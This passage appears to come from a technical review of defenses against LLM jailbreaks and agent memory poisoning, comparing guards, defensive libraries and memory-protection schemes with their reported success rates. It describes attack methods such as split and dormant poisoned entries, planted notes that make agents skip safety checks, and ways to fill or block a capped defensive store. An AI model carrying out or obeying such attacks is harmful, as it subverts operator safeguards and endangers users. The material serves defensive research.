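The memory had no clear benefit on agent tasks. The guard let through 36.2% of harmful requests without memory and an average of 43.6% with the frozen stores. These comparisons are rough, because the averages without memory include undisguised harmful requests, which are easier to catch, and come from a later build of the system. The frozen stores for agent tasks were also built from only eight pairs. The memory did reduce false refusals on these tasks, so it may mainly have made the guard more permissive.

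Withholding an attack from the store seems to have helped it less when the store still covered a similar attack. PAIR and TAP work in much the same way, so when one was withheld, the store still covered the other. On agent tasks, withholding either of them changed its success rate by no more than about two points, while withholding any of the other four attacks raised its rate by 11 to 32 points. The chat results follow a similar pattern, although TAP gained almost eight points there. The frozen stores were also built from fewer examples than the full ones, which should have weakened the defense against every attack, but that wouldn't explain why PAIR and TAP gained so little.

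The earlier tests, in which Choi and colleagues built the store from one attack and tried it on the others, support the same conclusion. The weak results mostly involve PAP, which uses persuasive arguments. On chat requests, entries learned from FlipAttack, which scrambles letters and has little in common with PAP, transferred poorly to it. On agent tasks, entries learned from every other attack transferred poorly to PAP.

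Even if Dabas and colleagues are right about how people invent attacks, that may not give a library much protection. PAP draws on a published list of 40 persuasion techniques, so its parts were hardly new, yet it had the highest success rate of the withheld attacks on both benchmarks. A library needs entries for the parts an attacker uses, and the guard must also recognize those parts in fluent text. Their claim is therefore more useful for deciding what to put in a library than for predicting how the library will perform against the next attack.

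### Broader coverage and false refusals

When MEMBRANE learned from the 12 streams, it also refused more harmless requests in 11 of them. On chat requests, the increases were small, and no final FRR exceeded 5.4%. On agent tasks, the average FRR roughly doubled, from 6.4% to 13.8%.

In the PAP stream on agent tasks, the ASR fell by 39.4 points and the FRR rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The combined F1 score still rose from 41.0 to 73.2. If an operator received 10,000 requests, of which 100 were attacks of this kind, the defense would stop about 39 more attacks after learning but also refuse about 1,180 more harmless requests. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one successful attack can do.

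Choi and colleagues also built the system up one component at a time, which shows where the protection and the false refusals come from.

| What the guard receives | Chat: ASR | Chat: FRR | Agent: ASR | Agent: FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Past requests with the guard's verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Structured descriptions of attacks | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
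| The same, with conditions for blocking and permitting | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| The same, learned from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, with the relevance critic | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

Storing past requests with their verdicts, the version closest to a plain demonstration library, caught only about 10 more of every 100 chat attacks. Replacing the stored requests with general descriptions of attacks caught many more, but the FRR more than tripled. A broad description such as "uses a research purpose to justify the request" also fits many honest requests. Learning from pairs of harmful and harmless examples brought the FRR back to 3.7% on chat requests without losing protection. The conditions for permitting requests had done little before this, probably because they were nearly empty until the system had harmless examples to learn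 from.

The harmless chat requests in these tests were fairly easy to recognize as harmless. Annotators rated how harmful they looked at 1.23 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Choi and colleagues therefore also used two outside collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. With its memory, MEMBRANE refused 9.1% of XSTest and 33.5% of OR-Bench-Hard. Without the memory, it refused 16.0% and 56.9%. It blocked about 90% of plainly harmful requests either way, so the memory did help. But an operator whose users often ask innocent questions about dangerous subjects should still expect many false refusals. These tests used a frozen store, so it is unclear whether the benefit survives continued learning.

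*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes another learning defense, which starts with an empty memory and adds a rule only after an attack has succeeded. Each rule describes the disguise and leaves out the topic. A model first labels each request as harmless or as using some kind of disguise, and the system applies at most two rules to those labeled as disguised. Hu and Hooi report that refusals of harmless requests do not increase as the memory grows. The initial label probably explains much of this, since most ordinary requests never reach the rules. But an attack labeled as harmless also bypasses the rules, and the system doesn't learn from it even if it succeeds.

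### Retraining instead of adding entries

The best evidence on new threats in deployment comes from a guard that is updated by retraining. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, the system the security company Sangfor uses to update its commercial guard, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each update starts when Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system checks them, keeps every one that the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and drops many of the easy ones. It then retrains the guard, starting from the original base model, on all the examples kept so far.

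The new version goes into service if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points. This is the usual F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flagged requests that were harmful, so it isn't comparable with MEMBRANE's. A version that falls short gets further training or new data, and after two failures people take over.

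An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Between April and June 2026, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It needed help with the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples write that language poorly.

The successive versions of the guard also show how much earlier updates helped with later threats.

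| Threat, in order of arrival | F1, original guard | F1, just before its own update | F1, after its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about which country a territory belongs to | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play disguises | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical disguises | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

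Earlier updates improved detection of later threats by 3 to 11 points, and the targeted updates added another 11 to 74 points. Only the last two threats are jailbreak techniques, so only they are relevant to the idea that new attacks recombine old ones. The training data also covered few earlier techniques. Still, the guard had already trained on role-play and on requests rewritten in classical Chinese when mathematical disguises arrived, and it remained far below the standard for release.

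Ming and colleagues argue that defenses that store attacks, including MEMBRANE, cannot store an attack until they have encountered it and generalize weakly to its variants. The first objection also applies to SESG, which has to wait for examples too. Ming and colleagues did not test any defense that stores attacks, and MEMBRANE's results on chat requests suggest that the second objection is too broad.

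Choi and colleagues compared MEMBRANE with its underlying guard retrained on the interactions that had filled MEMBRANE's store. The retrained guard let through only 0.9% of withheld chat attacks on average but refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless requests. The frozen store let through 23.5% of the attacks and refused 2.5% to 5.0% of harmless requests. By the end of the streams, the learning store let through 12.7% and refused 3.6% to 5.4%, though by then it had been exposed to the attack and the retrained guard had not. On OR-Bench-Hard, the retrained guard refused 94.1% of harmless requests.

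Sangfor's results suggest that retraining needn't have this effect. After the gambling update, its guard caught 98.9% of harmful requests on that subject and wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless ones. SESG used thousands of examples, and all the harmless ones for new subjects closely resembled harmful ones. The retrained version of MEMBRANE's guard learned from a few dozen pairs.

A library can be updated faster than a guard can be retrained. MEMBRANE, Choi and colleagues' system, can write an entry between two requests, and the entry affects only requests that retrieve it, whereas retraining changes the guard's behavior everywhere. But using a library adds processing time to every request. On the researchers' hardware, MEMBRANE took an average of 12.9 seconds per chat request, or 2.3 seconds without the relevance critic. An operator could reasonably add entries on the day an attack appears and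 retrain the guard soon afterwards.

### Harmful content that looks ordinary

Most of the attacks above use a disguise, which gives a search program or a guard something to recognize. Three of Sangfor's threats had no disguise. A request for a betting strategy reads like any other request for advice, and some of the false claims about territory appeared in trivial questions, including one about hot pot. Only the subject of such requests is new, and Ming and colleagues note that neither their form nor their phrasing marks them as attacks.

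AdaptiveGuard is a guard that retrains itself when it detects unusual inputs. In Ming and colleagues' tests, it reached an F1 score of 93.6 on requests in classical Chinese but only 18.8 on territorial claims and 70.1 on physical-harm misinformation. Its detector did not flag the last two categories as unusual, so the guard never started retraining on them. Hu and Hooi's memory could fail in the same way, since an undisguised harmful request would probably get the harmless label.

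Whether such content counts as harmful also depends on the operator's policy. Sangfor's categories follow the rules where it operates, and a guard developed elsewhere may deliberately allow a statement about disputed territory. Other companies' guards therefore perform poorly on Sangfor's tests partly because their policies differ. A newly prohibited subject still leaves an operator with the same kind of coverage gap as a new disguise does.

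Safety Context Retrieval searches its defensive library largely by the disguise an attack uses, so a plain request on a new subject, such as gambling, has no close match. The search still returns four refusals, but they concern other subjects and are unlikely to make the model refuse the gambling request. If the library also stores harmless requests, the closest entries may be questions about card games with helpful answers.

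To find such gaps, Ming and colleagues measure how far each request lies from the guard's training data. Their novelty score is

s(x) = (1/k) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

where φ gives the embedding of a text and the sum runs over the k training examples x′ nearest to the request x. They use k = 10. The system keeps requests that score higher than 99% of the training examples do when each is compared with the rest. It groups these requests by similarity, and the security team reviews any group of at least 30. In practice, most new subjects still came to light because customers reported them, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling.

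An operator could compute the same score for a defensive library. In the original five-entry example, the first request had similarities of 0.86, 0.81 and 0.78 to its three nearest entries, for a score of 0.18. The evasive rewording had similarities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.38, for a score of 0.56, so it would stand out. But when the library also held harmless entries, the request reworded as an editing task had similarities of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.60. Its score of 0.27 is much closer to that of a request the library covers, because the score measures only how close the nearest entries are, not whether they are the right ones.

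Measuring distance only to the refusal entries would raise that score to 0.44, but it would also give a high score to nearly every ordinary request, because most requests are unlike any stored attack. Someone would then have to separate the coverage gaps from normal traffic, and a jailbreak that only one person uses would never form a group large enough to get a reviewer's attention.

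## Long-run studies of wrong and outdated entries

Measuring novelty can reveal requests that resemble no stored entry, but not requests whose closest entry is wrong. Wrong entries build up over time even if nobody attacks the store. Most of the evidence comes from studies of agent memories, and one study covers a trained jailbreak detector.

### How a correct entry becomes wrong

Entries most obviously become wrong or outdated when the policy changes, as in the five-entry example. Replacing the protected model can have a similar effect, since the same refusal examples made some models safer and others less safe. A guard that saves its own verdicts can also store a mistake and later use it as a precedent. An entry for a jailbreak that attackers have abandoned isn't wrong, but it takes up space, and deleting it is risky because attackers can go back to old methods.

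Replacing the encoder makes every stored embedding outdated at once, because each encoder arranges texts in its own way and old embeddings can't be compared with new ones. If the new embeddings have a different length, the search stops with an error. If the lengths match, the search still returns k entries but picks them more or less at random, without warning. The operator has to embed every stored text again and reset any similarity threshold.

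A library is harder to repair after a policy change. In an invented example, an operator bars questions about testing a login page for weaknesses, and its library holds three such questions, each paired with a refusal. The operator then takes on security firms as customers and allows these questions, so a developer adds one with a helpful answer. When a customer asks something similar, the search (with k = 4) returns the refusals at similarities of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 and the helpful answer at 0.84. Under the exponential weighting from the earlier illustration, the refusals get 89% of the weight, and the model would probably refuse a request that the policy now allows.

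### Old and new versions in one store

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search ranks an outdated version of a fact first. It used questions about the current state of 468 facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Similarity search put an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date cut that to 4.9%, but old and new versions still appeared together in the top five for 97% of questions.

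Leaving the old version in the prompt can greatly reduce accuracy. Murshed compared two stores that always ranked the same statement first and differed only in the other results. When the prompt showed no dates, one of the models reading the results differed in accuracy by 29.5 points between the stores, and the other by 65.6 points. Safety Context Retrieval's prompts show no dates either. Sorting by date would work less well for refusals than for facts, because an old refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is still correct.

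Overwriting old versions works better if the program can recognize them. A rule that replaced the most similar entry, if its cosine similarity was above 0.60, ranked the current fact first 85.9% of the time. The rate fell to 51.3% when later statements used short forms of names. A disguised stored refusal may resemble a plainly worded new entry even less.

One change can also affect many entries. *PACMI* (2026) describes a benchmark for chains in which one memory supports a second, and a later decision relies on the second. In *STALE* (2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues tested models on 400 conflicts between old and new information, and the models performed poorly at recognizing when one change should invalidate related memories. Safety Context Retrieval stores many disguised requests for each attack, so withdrawing one rule could make the refusals of dozens of disguised requests wrong. If each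 entry recorded the rule it is based on, the operator could find all the affected entries without a similarity search.

### Agents that follow their own records

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic. For each task, the agent received one to four similar past tasks as demonstrations. Most tests used GPT-4o-mini.

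The researchers compared rules for adding and deleting records. In a "model check", a language model judged whether the result was good enough to store. An "answer check" compared the result with the known right answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

| Rule | Hospital: accuracy (records) | Driving: success (records) | Network: accuracy (records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
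| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Model check | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Model check, delete poor records | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Model check, delete poor and unused records | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |
| Answer check | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Answer check, delete poor records | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
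| Answer check, delete poor and unused records | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

All three agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, though the network agent did only slightly worse. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following", meaning that the more a task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied stored outputs, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. They also plotted running averages, which can rise together just because the store is growing.

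A test on AgentDriver gives better evidence. The researchers kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced each stored path with the correct one. This error-free version performed better from the start, and its lead grew when the agent saved everything or relied on the model check. Errors in old records therefore lowered performance and carried over into new records. With the answer check, the agent started behind the error-free version but passed it after about 2,000 tasks.

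### What deletion changed

The rule for poor records deletes record i once more than n tasks have retrieved it, if those tasks went badly on average:

(1 / nᵢ) Σ Φ(task) ≤ β

Here nᵢ is the number of tasks that retrieved the record, and Φ is the checker's score for each. With EHRAgent and the answer check, the thresholds were n = 5 and β = 0.7. A record that six tasks had used, four of them successfully, would average 0.67 and be deleted. Many of the deleted records matched the new task well but had little influence on the output. A defensive entry has the same weakness when the search retrieves it but the model ignores it.

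Deletion improved the store when the checker was good and made it worse in two of the three cases when the checker was weak. With the model check, the network agent ended up about 7 points below the version that had never added a record. Xiong and colleagues report that selective adding and deleting gained an average of 10 points over saving everything, a figure that seems to pool the two checkers. In their tables, using both deletion rules gained about 17 points with the answer check and 4.5 with the model check. A guard that learns during use is closer to the weaker case, because it isn't given the right answers.

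Deleting unused records alone lowered scores by less than 2 points in every case and shrank the stores by 60% to 85%. The agents also performed well when the researchers grouped the tasks so that their type changed abruptly. With its memory capped at 100 records, EHRAgent still did better than it did with its fixed starting memory.

Deleting unused entries would be risky for a defensive library, however. EHRAgent dropped any record that none of the last 200 tasks had retrieved. A library with 50,000 entries and k = 4 can return at most 800 different entries over 200 requests, so the same rule would delete over 98% of it. Even with a longer period, entries for rare attacks would be deleted first. An attacker could wait until the entry for an old jailbreak was deleted and then reuse that jailbreak.

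### Harmless records that weaken refusals

Correct records can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store lessons only from harmless tasks. Attacks then succeeded more often against all seven models on all three safety tests. On one test of web agents, the success rate rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Adding the same amount of other text to the prompt had little effect, so the stored lessons caused most of the change. None of the models recovered, and safety was still declining in runs of over 800 steps.

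A test of a coding agent supports the same conclusion. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after the agent had accumulated memory.

These results seem to contradict Sun, Liu and Weng, who found that a history of ordinary tasks made a model much safer. The results may differ because their agents saw a plain history, while these agents retrieved lessons on how to complete tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that stored refusals reduced the problem but made the agents refuse harmless tasks. An operator who adds helpful answers to a defensive library should therefore test whether refusals weaken as those entries accumulate.

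### Keeping the checker's result with each record

Memory systems usually discard a checker's judgment once it has admitted a record. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *MemGuard*, a memory system for task agents that keeps the judgment and reuses it. A language model scores each finished task from 1 to 5 on four points: whether the agent completed it, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid and whether the lesson would transfer. The system converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1. A record becomes active only if its score is at least 0.70 and its confidence is at least 0.60. Four 4s meet the score threshold at 0.75, but three 4s and a 3 miss it at 0.69.

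The score, confidence and label stay with the record and affect its rank in searches, whether it merges with another record and when the system archives it. Signs of staleness also lower its rank, but the penalty is at most 0.15, while relevance can add 0.40. A stale record can therefore still rank above a fresher one if it matches the task much better.

MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. It beat ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier memory system tested, by 2.4 to 7.9 points. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that used the checker only once, when an entry was admitted, and concluded that this filtering is not the main source of the gain. Their results support this in 11 of the 16 combinations. But on WebArena, a test of web tasks, the single check accounted for most of the gain with three of the four models.

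The longest test covered 2,294 software issues in the order they were created. MemGuard's lead over ReasoningBank averaged 3.0 points, growing from zero in the first fifth of the issues to 5.9 in the last fifth. These figures come from only two runs per system, but the steady growth is consistent with bad records accumulating in ReasoningBank's store.

The researchers also traced the effects of the checker's mistakes. In 800 audited decisions, it accepted 60 records it should have rejected. Later checks blocked 38, leaving 22 active. Of those 22, 18 were retrieved, 12 influenced an action, and 6 were associated with a failed task. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the checker's labels at random, MemGuard lost up to 2.6 points less than the version with a single check. Random errors are easier to tolerate than errors chosen by an attacker. Nobody has tested the system as a guard.

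MemGuard might also handle a policy change badly. When two similar records recommend different actions, it compares their labels, scores and confidence before checking which is newer. In the login-page example, the old refusals were correct when the checker scored them. If they scored higher than the new answer, MemGuard would favor the outdated refusals.

### Caps and duplicate rules

Choi and colleagues maintain MEMBRANE's store more simply, using the two rules mentioned earlier to cap it at 200 entries and reject near-copies. The cap keeps the store small enough for a person to read. A larger store isn't always better, since doubling MemGuard's limit from 512 to 1,024 records changed its success rate on WebArena from 58.4% to 57.7%. The duplicate rule stops copies of one lesson from filling all five search results.

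Both rules could also help an attacker, though this is an inference that no source tests. MEMBRANE rejects new entries when the store is full, and its planner deletes an entry only if the search returned it and it misled the guard. An attacker could feed the system lessons about invented tricks that no real request resembles. The search would rarely return these entries, so the planner would rarely delete them. If the store held 120 genuine entries, 80 such lessons would fill it, and MEMBRANE could not add an entry for the next jailbreak. The duplicate rule makes this harder because the 80 lessons would have to differ from one another.

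An attacker could also plant a false entry in a region before a correct one is added. Normally the planner could update the false entry. But if the entry has the low weight of 0.1 that MEMBRANE can give unvetted text, the search won't return it. The planner would then try to create a correct entry, and the duplicate rule would reject it. The coverage gap would stay open even though the planted text never reaches the guard. Leaving unvetted entries out of the duplicate check and the count toward the cap should prevent this.

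The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists a related threat, "safety memory dilution", and attributes it to attackers who can plant outside text.

### Jailbreaks over ten months

Nobody appears to have followed a defensive library over months. MEMBRANE's longest streams contained 640 requests, and false refusals rose in most of them as MEMBRANE learned. The closest study, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), tested a trained detector on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

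Piet and colleagues retrained a jailbreak detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, and worked as well as retraining on human labels. Training a detector on its own verdicts is therefore not always harmful, at least when attacks change slowly. They warn that the method fails against completely new attacks, and they assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

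The result may not apply to a library. A detector learns from thousands of labels at once, so a few mistakes have little influence, but a library may put a single mistaken entry at the top of the prompt. The study also assumed that the correct label for a request never changes, so it doesn't cover policy changes like the one in the login-page example.

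## Tests of measures that protect the store

An operator can try to keep a bad entry out of the store, keep it out of the prompt, limit what it can affect once it is in the prompt, or weaken it later. Researchers have tested all four kinds of measure, but only on agent memories, except for the low weight that Choi and colleagues gave unvetted entries in MEMBRANE.

### Filtering entries before storage

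A write-time filter decides whether to store each new entry. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats* that such filters miss entries that become harmful only later. Their benchmark, which shares only its name with the MemPoison attack described earlier, has 1,227 cases at three levels.

1. **Direct.** One entry is harmful by itself, such as a false notice that a company's server has moved to an address the attacker controls.
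2. **Split.** Several entries each look ordinary. One mentions that there are two servers, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address. The harm appears when the agent retrieves them together.
3. **Dormant.** An entry matters only in a certain situation, such as an instruction to send an outsider a copy of the month-end report.

The researchers planted the entries through normal channels, then gave the agent a task and counted how often its answer matched the attacker's target. The table gives averages over ten models.

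| Defense | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Model as judge before storage | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Ranking by reliability of source | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several of these combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

None of these defenses lowered accuracy on clean tasks by more than 0.7 points. The consistency check's results support the argument, since it stopped 89% of the direct attacks that would have succeeded but only 56% of the split ones and 64% of the dormant ones. The judge model's results support it only in part, since it stopped 73% of direct attacks and 57% of split ones, but 75% of dormant ones. The dormant result makes sense, because an instruction to copy reports to an outsider looks suspicious whatever the date.

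To confirm that split attacks work through combination, Gao and colleagues removed planted entries from the retrieved set and ran the task again. For two entries i and j, they computed

interaction = effect of removing i + effect of removing j − effect of removing both

If an attack needs both entries, removing either one stops it, and the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries contribute independently, the result is 0. The average for split attacks was 0.18, so the entries did interact, but far less than if every attack had needed both. In 39% of cases, the fragments entered the store but the search failed to return all of them together, which is a weakness specific to split attacks.

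A false statement can get past a filter without being split or dormant. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory, about 1.2% of its contents. The memory's four-stage filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test, but it accepted all 360. The agent's accuracy on questions fell from 85% to 30%.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) offers a proof that no deterministic content filter that judges an entry only by its text and the request can guarantee a limit below 100% on an attack's success in the worst case. The proof assumes that the attacker has unlimited resources and can adapt to the filter, and that for any request and any similarity threshold, some fluent text exceeds the threshold. The attacker writes a long text on the right topic and adds a false claim, which barely changes the embedding. According to the theorem, the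 filter accepts this entry.

The theorem is broader than its proof supports. A filter that accepted only texts from an approved list would also decide on content alone, but fluency alone would not get a text past it. The proof does apply to filters that judge topic and fluency, which can't tell a false statement from a true one.

### Signing entries

Sharma's own defense, SMSR, protects the store without judging the text. Its first component is a trusted server that uses a secret key to compute a code from each entry's text, session and time. The search ignores any entry without a valid code. An attacker who breaks into the database without the key can add entries, but those entries never reach the model.

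The test used an assistant that answered 15 questions about a fictional company's policies. False policies written directly into the database succeeded 93% to 100% of the time with no defense, 87% to 100% with a set of content filters, and 0% with signatures.

Signatures don't stop a hostile authorized user, because the server signs anything submitted by the normal route. SMSR's second component, meant for this case, retrieves up to 20 candidates, draws five at random and answers from those, and repeats this five times. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

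With one hostile entry among m candidates, the chance that a draw contains it is 5/m. If every such draw produces a malicious answer, and such answers need three of the five votes to win, the attack succeeds with probability

δ = Σ C(5, i) (5/m)ⁱ (1 − 5/m)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 3, 4, 5

| Legitimate entries | Hostile entries | Upper limit δ | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
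| 10 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |

One hostile entry among ten legitimate ones still succeeded 37.8% of the time. Doubling the number of legitimate entries helped greatly, because random draws remove the advantage of ranking first. Sharma calculates that keeping the limit below 10% takes about 19 candidates for each hostile entry, so an operator would also need to restrict how many entries one user can write.

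The proof has a gap. It assumes that an attack needs a majority of malicious answers to succeed, but the system picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers, two correct ones and one that is neither would tie, and the system could break the tie in the attacker's favor. A system that only chose between refusing and complying would not have this problem.

Sharma also tested the defense against an attacker who only talked to the agent and let it write the false entry itself. The attack's success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%, but each question took ten model calls instead of one. Correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, apparently a difference of one question in 20.

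### Checking what actually happened

In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) object to SMSR on the grounds that a signature shows who wrote an entry but not whether the entry is true. They test this objection with an attack from *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), in which the attacker controls a plug-in that is allowed to write to the agent's memory. The attacker uses the plug-in to add notes implying that the agent has already completed a safety step, such as validating a source, so that the agent skips it.

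Reworded notes of this kind succeeded 99% of the time on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with signatures in place, about as often as with no defense. Rahman and Kim tested signing without SMSR's random draws, but the draws give little protection against an attacker who, like theirs, can write as many notes as needed.

The proposed alternative is a separate log of the safety steps the agent has actually performed. Only the trusted software that carries out actions can write to the log, and each entry includes a keyed authentication code that depends on the previous one, so tampering breaks the chain. When the agent proposes to skip a step, the system looks for a record of that step for that subject. If it finds none, or if the chain is broken, it performs the step.

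With the log, none of 300 reworded attacks succeeded on any of the three models. Always performing the step also stopped every attack, but it removed every legitimate chance to save work by skipping it, while the log preserved nearly all of them. A filter for suspicious wording stopped none of the reworded attacks on GPT-4o and blocked a third of legitimate skips.

The log protects only the decisions an operator has connected to it. Its records can also become outdated. A record that a source was validated last year still justifies skipping the check, even if the source has since changed.

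### Ranking by source

A memory system can let untrusted entries in but rank them lower. Karunanidhi's system adds a bonus for trusted sources to each entry's similarity score. At its original setting, the bonus could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. Phrasing the false statements like the expected questions had raised their similarity scores by 0.32, so the bonus made no detectable difference.

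A stronger setting worked by keeping untrusted entries out of the results. It raised the penalty to 0.245 points, while similarity could contribute at most 0.45, so an untrusted entry had to be 0.54 more similar than a trusted one to outrank it. When most untrusted content was harmless, accuracy under attack rose from 32% to 70%. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the search returned none of them and accuracy fell to 4%. MEMBRANE's low weight had the same all-or-nothing effect. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted entries the search may return, but has not built such a system.

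### Comparing the retrieved entries

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for retrieved memories that lead to unusual conclusions. The agent's model explains separately how each memory bears on the request, and the system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations. It drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the others and saves the rejected chain as a "lesson" in a second store. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if one is similar.

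A-MemGuard's designers report that it cut attack success by over 95%. The defense compares the retrieved entries and takes a vote among them. Its designers assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious, but the fraction can be much larger among the retrieved entries. In AgentPoison's tests, the search usually returned only planted entries. The comparison also needs more than one entry, so in a test adapted for *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, the system had to skip the check whenever it retrieved a single record.

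Papers by other researchers have since used A-MemGuard as a point of comparison, including *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) and *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The first row of the table shows the result of a simplified version of A-MemGuard.

| Study | Attack | Model | No defense | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | One false policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.3% | 3.8% |
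| Li and colleagues | MPBench | GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 13.1% |
| Li and colleagues | MPBench | GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 41.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | AgentPoison, hospital records | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 65.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | MINJA, hospital records | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.7% | 14.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | MINJA, question answering | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.8% | 68.6% |

Only the first result comes close to the original claim, and it is the least informative. Sharma's version compares an answer based on memory with one the model gives without it, and uses the second if they differ. The model has no information of its own about a fictional company, so this check would presumably reject true policies as well.

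A-MemGuard's vote fails more often when an attacker plants more paraphrases of the same claim. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time with three paraphrases and 68.1% with five. The search returned four entries at a time, so a few copies could easily form the majority that the system treats as normal. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das propose looking for coordinated attacks in the entries' metadata, which a comparison of contents ignores.

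### Limiting what an entry can authorize

Li and colleagues accept that injected claims will enter the memory, so they restrict how the agent may use them. Their defense, SAFE-Mem, gives each claim three labels. The claim's *kind* is what it would do if the agent adopted it. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are describing, stating a fact about someone, expressing a preference, setting a rule and granting a permission. The claim's *authority* is the strongest kind that its source may establish, and its *scope* is the people for whom that authority holds.

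Each claim has a kind and an authority, and the agent can use it only at the lower of those two levels. If a web page states that the user has approved a supplier, the claim's kind is permission, but a web page has only the authority to describe. The agent can therefore use the claim to report what the page said, but not to decide whether to pay the supplier. The system works out what each request needs and removes unsuitable claims before it ranks the rest.

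On MPBench, the study counts an attack as successful if the agent's answer endorses or acts on the injected memory. "Recall" is the share of the user's own requests to remember something that the agent later answered correctly.

| Defense | ASR, GPT-5.6-terra | ASR, GPT-4o-mini | Recall, GPT-5.6-terra | Recall, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Withhold everything derived from outside content | 2.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
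| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 6.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

With SAFE-Mem, the attack success rate was 1.5% on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9% on Qwen3.8-Flash. SAFE-Mem stored the injected claim in 38% of attacks on GPT-5.6-terra and 58% on GPT-4o-mini, but the claim reached the prompt for the later request in only 1.1% and 2.8% of cases, respectively. When the system included unsuitable claims with a warning label instead of leaving them out, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.2% to 19.6%.

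Rewriting the attacks to target individual parts of SAFE-Mem raised their success rate by at most 1.4 points, because nothing written on a web page can change the page's authority. The designers name two limits. If an attacker persuades a user to save a claim, the claim gets the user's authority. A false statement also remains available as a report of what its source said.

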